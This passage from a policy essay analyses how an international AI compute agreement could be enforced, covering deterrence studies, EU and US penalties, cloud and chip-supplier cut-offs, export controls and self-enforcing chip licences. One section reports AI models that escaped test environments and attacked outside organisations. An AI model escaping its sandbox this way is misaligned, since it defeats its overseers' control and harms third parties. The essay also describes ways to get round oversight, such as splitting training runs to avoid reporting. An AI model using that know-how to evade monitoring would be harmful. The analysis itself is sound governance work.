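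Almost all the evidence that certainty deters, however, concerns the chance of arrest. Nagin says the research does not show whether policies that make prison more likely after an arrest deter anybody. AI verification also raises the chance of being caught, but an arrest does harm in itself, because people can lose their jobs, friends and reputations whatever a court later decides. A missing proof may have no such effect on a developer, and it may have no effect at all on a state.

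In an experiment with unpaid court fines, the threat of a short jail stay persuaded people to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that certainty deters only when it brings "a distasteful consequence".

He also thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being present where it might occur, and much less by solving crimes afterwards. A current probe on every declared chip would be a sentinel of sorts. But sentinels deter some offences more than others. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while the effect on fraud was smaller. An undeclared training run, planned in secret for months, is more like fraud than robbery.

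### Swift and certain punishment in Hawaii

The best-known attempt to build a system of punishment on certainty began in Honolulu in 2004. Judge Steven Alm had noticed that people on probation, who serve a sentence in the community under conditions such as staying off drugs, could break the rules many times before being punished. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes how unpunished violations led to more violations. Probation officers did not have time to report every violation, nor courts to hear them all, so each one carried little risk of punishment. Probationers therefore committed more of them, which stretched the officers and courts further. When a penalty did come, it was often months or years in prison.

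Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) replaced rare, heavy penalties with frequent, light ones. A judge warned each probationer in open court that every violation would have consequences. New participants took six random drug tests a month, compared with one scheduled test on ordinary probation. Those who failed usually went to jail for a few days. Officers reported violations on a two-page form, and hearings took less than seven minutes on average. The judges at first disagreed about how long jail stays should be, but their sentences converged once they learned that longer stays did not reduce drug use further.

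A randomised trial that began in 2007 assigned 493 eligible probationers to either HOPE or ordinary probation. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* gives the results after one year. Police had arrested 21 per cent of the HOPE group for new offences, compared with 47 per cent of the control group. HOPE participants failed 13 per cent of their drug tests, compared with 46 per cent for the control group, and missed 9 per cent of their appointments, compared with 23 per cent. Courts revoked probation for 7 per cent of HOPE participants, compared with 15 per cent of the control group, and sentenced the HOPE group to about half as many days behind bars.

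The advantage shrank with time. *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the same groups for 76 months and found an average of 0.91 new charges per person under HOPE and 1.12 under ordinary probation. If HOPE had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of that size about 9 per cent of the time. Drug charges accounted for most of the gap. The difference in returns to prison was more lasting, with 13 per cent returning under HOPE and 27 per cent under ordinary probation.

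Hawken and colleagues also found that punishment under HOPE was far from certain. Probationers rated the risk of a sanction higher than their officers did, and the officers rated it higher than the records justified. Only 38 probationers answered the survey, but their answers suggest that some of HOPE's deterrent effect came from its reputation. An AI regulator could benefit from a similar reputation for a while, but probably not for as long, because a company's lawyers can look up how often the regulator has punished anyone.

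### The replication in four other places

Hawken and Kleiman warned that other places might not match these results, because HOPE needed officers, courts, police and jails to act together at short notice. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of HOPE in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The researchers randomly assigned 743 probationers to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation.

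Reoffending differed little between the groups. Police arrested 40 per cent of the HOPE group and 44 per cent of the others. Courts convicted 28 per cent of the HOPE group and 26 per cent of the others of new offences, and revoked probation for 25 per cent and 22 per cent respectively. With groups this large, chance could easily produce a gap of up to five percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit, but not with anything like Hawaii's 26-point reduction in arrests. HOPE also cost more, mostly because of the extra jail and treatment. The team's earlier journal article, *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), concluded that HOPE was unlikely to give better outcomes at lower cost for broad classes of moderate- and high-risk probationers.

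Poor delivery does not explain the result. Between 91 and more than 99 per cent of violations led to a sanction, depending on the county. The sanction was usually jail, and the average stay was four to six days. The counties were less successful at acting quickly. Only one held at least 60 per cent of its hearings within three days of the violation, though more than three-quarters of violators had a hearing within a week.

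A better defence of HOPE is that the ordinary probation it was compared with was already strong. In two counties, courts revoked probation for only 9 and 13 per cent of the ordinary group, which left little room for improvement. In another, probation officers could already order short jail stays. Lattimore and colleagues accept that HOPE may have worked about as well as ordinary probation, rather than not at all. Judge Alm objected that he had designed HOPE around rehabilitation, with sanctions in support, and that the trial tested a version centred on sanctions. Lattimore and colleagues reply that the counties already assessed people's needs and referred them to treatment, and that HOPE was added to those services, as it would have been in Hawaii.

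Even on a generous reading, the trial undermines the idea that swift, certain and mild sanctions work everywhere. After a year, HOPE participants were more confident than the control group that a judge would respond to violations. Yet most of those who gave longer interviews said they had not thought much about punishment before breaking a rule. Programme staff worried that a few days in jail did not frighten the most antisocial participants. For those people, punishment was nearly certain, but its severity, F, was too low.

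HOPE had some effect on the behaviour it monitored. Participants in the four counties were less likely to miss appointments with their officers, and fewer of them tested positive for drugs in the researchers' own tests. Their wider offending stayed about the same. An AI developer might likewise keep to a closely monitored compute cap without becoming more careful about risks that nobody monitors.

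### What a fine means to an AI company

Hawken and Kleiman attribute HOPE's success in Hawaii partly to the recklessness of many offenders, who ignore distant and unlikely threats. An AI developer with lawyers and a finance department can make a reasonable estimate of its expected penalty. It is probably more responsive than a probationer to a penalty that exceeds the gain from a violation, but it is also better placed to treat a smaller penalty as a cost of doing business.

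Europe has the heaviest fines. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has held enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

For a developer that sells $50 billion a year, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual sales is $1.5 billion. Suppose that skipping a required risk assessment lets the developer release a model early and add 10 per cent, or $5 billion, to its annual sales. If 40 per cent of that is profit, the developer gains $2 billion. Even if the maximum fine were certain, it would not deter the company. If the overall chance of punishment is 0.228, the expected fine is only $342 million.

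The Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may be a bigger threat than a fine. If a fifth of the same company's sales came from Europe, losing them for six months would cost it 10 per cent of its annual sales, over three times the maximum fine. But withdrawing a popular model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, which gives the Commission a reason to hesitate and so makes a sanction less likely.

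American state penalties are much smaller. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and for them the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. It would take 1,500 violations, each fined the maximum, to match the EU's ceiling for the $50 billion developer. The publicity may matter more than the fine, since a finding that a company lied about its safety tests could drive away customers and staff, though nobody has a good estimate of that loss.

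The main bills in the US Congress in late 2026 relied more on stopping dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block such models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

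If developers need approval before selling a model, they cannot sell first and pay the fine later. This requirement is less effective against a model that a company trains in secret and uses only for its own research. In the cold-store case, confiscation would be a more useful penalty. If the 4,000 undeclared chips were worth $20,000 each, seizing them would cost the company $80 million, and inspectors already inside the building could take them quickly. Criminal charges against directors would add a penalty that the company cannot pay on their behalf.

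### Known facts and no sanction yet

A current case in Europe shows what happens when detection and attribution are not in doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The companies reported their own incidents, so nobody needed a cryptographic proof to find out who was involved.

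In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

Whether the AI Act covers the incidents remains in dispute. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The formula therefore needs another factor, the chance that the established facts amount to a violation. If that chance is one half, the overall chance of a penalty halves, and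 better evidence about what the models did would not reverse this reduction.

The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, after OpenAI's disclosure, and a careful regulator would want the companies' answers before opening a case. The delay since July therefore does not show that the Commission is unwilling to punish. But by early December, the known facts had not led to a formal investigation or a fine.

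Punishing the companies could also make the next incident harder to detect, because a developer that expects the maximum fine for reporting an incident may stay silent. A regulator can preserve the incentive to report by charging a company that reports itself no more than the expected penalty for staying silent. For the $50 billion developer, with the same 0.228 chance of punishment, that cap would be $342 million instead of $1.5 billion. Logs that a company cannot alter would make silence riskier, so the regulator could charge more without discouraging disclosure.

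### What carries over to states

A treaty body can fine a state, but it cannot collect from a government that refuses to pay. HOPE could enforce its penalties. When a probationer missed a drug test, local police or federal marshals went looking for him, and a long prison sentence remained possible if he kept breaking the rules. A few days in jail could be the normal penalty because he had no way to refuse it. If a state ignores a small penalty, the other states have to impose a larger one or give up. If the state ignores that penalty too, they need someone who can use force against it, which brings back the problem Iklé raised.

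The claim is strongest when a company breaks the rules and its government wants to enforce them. A treaty can require each member to make undeclared training a crime under its own law, and its police and courts can then impose and collect a modest penalty. If the company behind the cold store had deceived its own government, near-certain detection and a moderate penalty might well be enough.

The argument also applies, to some extent, to a government that breaks the rules itself but values its place in the agreement. Other states can withhold chips or shared technology without its consent. They are more likely to carry out small, automatic sanctions agreed in advance than to launch air strikes, so agreeing on such sanctions makes punishment more likely. For a minor breach, such as a late declaration or a training run slightly over the cap, losing access to new chips for a few months could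 easily outweigh the benefit of the violation.

If a government expects superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance, even certain punishment would deter it only if the penalty exceeded that gain. A delayed chip shipment would be far too small a penalty.

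## The case for cloud providers and chip makers as enforcers

Cloud providers and chip makers can act against a developer without waiting for a court or a council. A cloud provider can stop a training run on rented chips by suspending the developer's account. A developer that owns its chips still depends on the maker for replacements, software updates and the next generation. Suspending an account or refusing a sale takes only hours once the company decides to act.

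Unlike a fine, a cut-off mainly reduces the gain G in the earlier formula, because a developer that loses its chips halfway through a run may have gained very little. It could therefore stop even a state that would accept any penalty the others were willing to impose. But a customer that has saved its last snapshot can resume elsewhere and lose only time. Most cut-offs are restorative in Iklé's sense, and they deter only if the customer cannot get chips elsewhere.

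### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for compute providers. They would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and restrict customers that break the rules. Banks already do similar work under anti-money-laundering law, and so do airlines when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding. As enforcers, providers could turn away an unlicensed developer, refuse to host an unapproved model, or shut down a model that starts behaving like a computer worm.

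Cloud providers already have most of the information they need in their billing systems. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can tell roughly whether a job is training or inference, and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's code. It cannot tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To show either, the customer would have to open its code or supply the kind of attestation described earlier.

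Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

A developer can also avoid being reported by splitting a training run among providers. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, which takes an H100 about 694,000 hours at the speed assumed earlier, and each provider must report any customer that reaches half of that. A developer that divides the run equally among three providers uses about 231,000 chip-hours at each, so none of them reports it. Slow connections between the sites would make the run less efficient, but catching it would require pooling the providers' records, and whoever held those records would know more about the industry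 than any single provider does.

### The law in late 2026

Identity checks on customers would make this harder to hide, but the United States has no general requirement for them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the department could also have imposed prohibitions on customers from certain jurisdictions. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed in April 2024.

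Export law has filled part of the gap. American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but long left those companies free to rent the same chips abroad. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) described remote access as the easiest way around the controls. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the administration acted before the bill became law. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026.

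The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced American chips to supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Networked sites that share work count as one. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers chips knowing that the chips will serve such customers needs a licence, as does a data centre that starts serving them later. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days to get one.

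The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This amounts to a customer check, but one based on nationality rather than conduct. A Chinese firm needs permission to rent 1,000 H100s even for harmless research, while an American firm could hide a dangerous training run from its cloud provider without breaking the rule. An AI agreement could use the same process, but it would have to give providers different things to look for.

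### Few suppliers, in sequence

The same logic applies further back in the supply chain, where there are fewer companies. A buyer needs every stage to work, so the only firm at a given stage can block the buyer by refusing, though competing firms would all have to refuse.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 1 |
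| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan | 1, or a few |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 3 |
| Design and sale of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others | Mostly United States | Several |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Mostly United States, also China | Dozens |

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives a 2023 figure of over 90 per cent for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips. The table describes the supply chain that most of the world's developers use. China is building its own version of each stage, so Chinese developers have other, though worse, options.

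The suppliers with the fewest rivals are badly placed to punish a single developer. ASML sells to chip factories, which make chips for everybody, so it could not stop one developer without also hurting that developer's law-abiding competitors. TSMC could refuse to make chips for Nvidia, but it could not cut off just one of Nvidia's customers. Only the companies that sell chips or rent them out can single out a violator, and a violator refused by one of them can turn to another. Suppliers could pass a refusal down the chain, with TSMC making chips only for designers that promise not to sell to certain developers, but someone would have to maintain a shared list of those developers.

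A chip maker has little left to withhold after a sale. The chips keep running for years, and only about 78 per cent of them can be traced to an owner, according to the Epoch AI estimates cited earlier. Losing support does more damage when equipment needs constant servicing. In October 2022, within days of new American export controls, the toolmakers Lam Research and KLA withdrew support staff from the Chinese memory manufacturer YMTC. YMTC stayed in business and turned to Chinese toolmakers.

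### What chip export controls have achieved

Export controls are the closest thing to a long trial of enforcement through suppliers, and smugglers have repeatedly tried to evade them. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips through front companies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found evidence of diverted chips in six months of government records. It says its count is almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the available documents.

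The case of Megaspeed weakens the argument for relying on sellers as enforcers. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm whose owners may have ties to China, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the firm after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department then took months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which cuts foreign firms off from American technology unless they get a licence. It did so on 23 November, after leaks had caused a public scandal. If the reports are right, Nvidia used its influence to protect a suspicious customer that it was better placed than anyone else to cut off.

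In 2025, American authorities secretly put tracking devices in AI chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A more systematic method uses a chip's response time to check its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip could delay its reply to seem further away but could not seem closer than it is. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server there.

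CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared this method with alternatives, including inventory software and video inspections. They judged a central system of such pings, backed by physical inspections, the most robust feasible option. It would cost a significant but manageable amount, give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also thought its shortcomings had received too little attention.

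IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify, and pings establish only the location. A chip that responds correctly from Malaysia may be running work for a tenant in Beijing. Inspectors also still have to go and look when a chip stops responding, because it may be in China, broken or switched off.

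Feldgoise and his co-authors want one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, they would have an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers that take the measurements, even if chip designers keep track of their own products.

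Rhodium Group's Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate what better enforcement could buy. They compare the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms. If Washington closed the smuggling and rental routes and stopped licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the American lead in 2027 would double from 6 times to 12 times. What happens by 2030 depends largely on Chinese factories:

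| Approach | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows well |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Chinese firms rent from large American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict enforcement more than triples the gap in one case and less than doubles it in the other. These are modelled scenarios, but they fit the idea that suppliers can punish a buyer only while it has no good substitute. The second row also matters for leverage, because a provider can cut off only the customers it serves. Keeping Chinese firms on American clouds would therefore preserve the threat but give them more computing in the meantime. There is little sign that China would accept this dependence. Tang and Tran find that permission to buy H200s has not changed its drive to replace American chips.

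### Location checks and the off-switch

The Chip Security Act, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. As drafted, it would allow physical inspections, statements from companies, or pings. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act was among the three bills under consideration in November, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

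The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them. He had no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not comment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research suggesting the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars.

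Nvidia has been much clearer about remote off-switches, which it opposes. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's security chief replied that its chips do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. He argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a government backdoor, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

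This is a strong argument against a secret switch that one party controls, since anyone who stole the key could disable hospitals as easily as a rogue data centre. It is weaker against the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring kill switches, and a chip's location can be checked by timing its reply, without any ability to turn it off. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to treat location checks and kill switches together, because a customer in Beijing may distrust both. Foster plans another bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to run, which would change what a chip maker can do after the sale.

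For now, Nvidia, the world's leading AI chip company, can refuse to sell chips but says it has no power to switch off those it has already sold. The 4,000 undeclared H100s in the cold store would therefore keep working even if Nvidia wanted to stop their owner from using them.

### Three cut-offs by Microsoft

Cloud and software companies have more immediate power, and in 2025 Microsoft used it against an Israeli intelligence unit and an Indian oil refiner. Whether Microsoft also used it against the International Criminal Court is disputed.

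On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired an outside law firm and reviewed its own financial records, emails and internal documents, but not the customer's data, which it had promised to keep private. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the story and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

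Microsoft investigated the case, judged it and imposed the penalty itself, and it announced no independent appeal. It acted seven weeks after journalists had done most of the detecting. Its own earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence of misuse. The penalty was also fairly easy to cope with. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An AI developer with seven weeks' warning would likewise have plenty of time to copy a model's weights.

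The Indian case went faster and ended differently. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's state oil company Rosneft holds 49 per cent. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. The only evidence was the sanctions list, and Nayara said it had no warning. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled.

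Nayara could appeal because Microsoft has a large business in India and has to answer to Indian courts. Many governments could protect a local company in the same way, which gives them close to a veto over a provider's decision. A company in a country where the provider has no staff, customers or assets would find it harder to appeal.

The third case concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court, and the discrepancy has never been fully resolved. The court still decided that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. Even a suspected cut-off gives other customers a reason to leave, so a provider that often cuts off customers will lose some of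 its power as an enforcer.

None of these cases involved a neutral finding that the customer had broken a rule. A cryptographic check could give the provider better evidence than a newspaper investigation, and do so faster than a seven-week review. The provider would still have to decide whether the customer deserved a hearing before it acted.

### Rivals, landlords and ways out

Providers also have a stake in how AI developers fare. Google and Microsoft build models and rent computing to companies that build competing ones, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider could treat an ambiguous alarm from a rival more harshly than one from a company it part-owns. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't escape the checks by calling its computing internal, but a firm that is both provider and developer would have to suspend its own access.

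Smaller providers face a simpler problem, which is that one customer can account for most of their revenue. Nscale, a London company, once earned 73 per cent of its revenue from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok (Faisal, 2026, *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*). A company in that position would have to give up most of its sales to punish its customer. It might do so if the law threatened it with something worse, but it is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

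Cloud providers can do little about chips on a customer's own premises. Ansari rates billing records as usable today but notes that they do not cover privately owned machines. Several leading developers now run their own data centres, so the most capable potential violators are the least exposed to enforcement by a cloud provider. The owner of the cold store has no cloud account to suspend. A chip maker could refuse to sell the owner more chips if it knew who the owner was, but the register leads only to a trading firm that no longer exists.

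Customers that do rent chips can move to another provider. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers would otherwise migrate to places with weaker oversight. Charles Mok, cited by Gear Live, wrote in The Diplomat that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries towards Chinese clouds. Few providers have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare, which limits where a frontier training run could move. A customer training near a low compute cap, where a thousand chips are enough, would have far more choice.

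### The governments behind the companies

Each company in the chain answers to a government. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes how global networks of trade and finance tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States has used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. American officials obtained its data after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and an EU decision.

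Cloud providers and chip makers are hubs of this kind. The customer records that Heim and colleagues want would serve as the panopticon, and suspending accounts would serve as the chokepoint. Farrell and Newman add that the state also needs laws and agencies able to use the hub, and the United States has both. Its export rules cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so it can restrict sales by TSMC as well as by Nvidia.

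Under the November 2026 rule, for example, Nscale has to ask the US government for permission to keep serving a Chinese customer, even though Nscale is British and the data centres are in Norway and Iceland. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip supply. A government that turns companies into enforcers can also favour its own companies. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies with American headquarters can ship to their own sites there if they file reports.

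The US policy that these companies follow is also unstable. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026, case by case and with conditions that included checks on customers and remote access. In March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the Commerce Department withdrew another global draft rule. The November rule then tightened the controls again, and BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Other members of an AI agreement would rely on companies whose instructions could change as power shifted between American departments.

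A company that resists its own government can expect trouble. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes the two court cases that followed. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. That ruling stood as of mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

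The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An enforcer needs that same ability. Anthropic supplies models rather than chips or data centres, and one split decision may not last, but a cloud provider considering whether to cut off a project run by its own government would certainly take the decision into account. Microsoft faced only modest consequences when it acted against a foreign military. The California ruling suggests that American courts may protect a company's right to object in public, which is narrower than a right to enforce rules against the Pentagon.

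Any cloud provider can suspend its own customers, and any chip seller can refuse a buyer. But a refusal works only if the other suppliers join in, and the US government is best able to make them do so, through export law. Other governments can block some cut-offs at home, as Nayara's case suggests, and China can supply part of what the Americans withhold. The companies therefore add enforcers and make enforcement faster, but Washington keeps most of the power to coordinate them.

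That may be acceptable to countries that trust the United States, and it would work best against a private developer abroad that rents its computing power and has no government backing. It would hardly work against an undeclared run by the US government or by a company under its protection. The Netherlands could in principle stop ASML from supplying the factories that make American chips. But ASML buys the light sources for its most advanced machines from its subsidiary in San Diego, and the US government could halt those shipments with an export order.

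## The case for chips that enforce the rules themselves

Somebody has to decide to impose a fine, embargo or account suspension, and enforcement often stalls at that decision. Some engineers would rather build AI chips that cannot do forbidden work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches to collecting income tax. An employer can withhold the tax before paying wages, or an inspector can discover an unpaid bill and pursue the money. A chip that blocks a forbidden training run works like the employer. It takes away the gain from cheating, as a cloud provider does when it cuts off a customer, but nobody has to order the chip to act.

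Chips that enforce the rules themselves would help most where punishment is weakest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of terrorist groups that do not care about penalties and powerful states that can resist them. But people would still have to write the rules and sign the permissions, and a dispute among them could protect a violator or stop everyone's chips.

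### Licences that expire

The simplest version is the operating licence that Representative Foster's planned bill would require. It is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one slows down or stops. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: the licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence allows a set amount of work, which the meter counts in hours, energy, memory transfers or arithmetic operations. James Petrie, who designed one such system, prefers to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip, because they are easy to track and fairly hard to falsify. When the allowance runs out, the throttle takes effect. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, it cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

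The licensing authority signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer stored in memory that cannot be changed, so owners cannot write their own licences. Each licence is valid for only one chip, so an owner cannot share it. Each also carries a higher serial number than the one before, so an owner cannot use it twice.

An ordinary off-switch stops the chip when it receives a command, but Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block that command. If the chip instead needs a fresh signature to continue, blocking messages won't keep it running.

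The hardware can be small. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential logic, and Ansari reports that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But Intel's customers can buy a licence, while a government whose training run is blocked may have no legal way to continue and has laboratories that could try to break the lock.

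The length of a licence determines how much a violator can do before a refusal to renew it takes effect. The cold store's chips need about a week to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a three-month licence would let them finish twelve runs of that size. Licences for one day's work would be much safer, and computers could easily produce the 230 or so signatures a second needed to cover the world's 20 million frontier chips. But a failure at the licensing authority could then halt the AI industry within a day.

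Licences would also make hidden chips harder to use. The owner of the cold store would have to keep requesting renewals for 4,000 numbered chips, and the authority could refuse any reported missing.

### Who can withhold a licence

A violator carries on when a council is deadlocked over sanctions. Licences reverse this, because a chip stops if the signers cannot agree to renew its licence.

If every government in a group must approve renewals, any one of them can stop any chip by not signing. Ansari suggests that requiring unanimous approval could reduce any one party's control over an off-switch, but this is true only when the governments are approving an order to shut down.

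Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that a signature from any one of several major states should be enough to license a chip, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects owners against a hostile government, but it also lets each signer protect its own violators. If the government behind the cold store can sign licences, its chips will never run out of them. The arrangement could still stop a company that no signing government wanted to defend.

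An operating licence makes a penalty quick and easy to impose, but somebody still has to decide whether each owner deserves a renewal. Fixed rules would remove more of that discretion.

### Rules inside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which would see all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also disable the chip.

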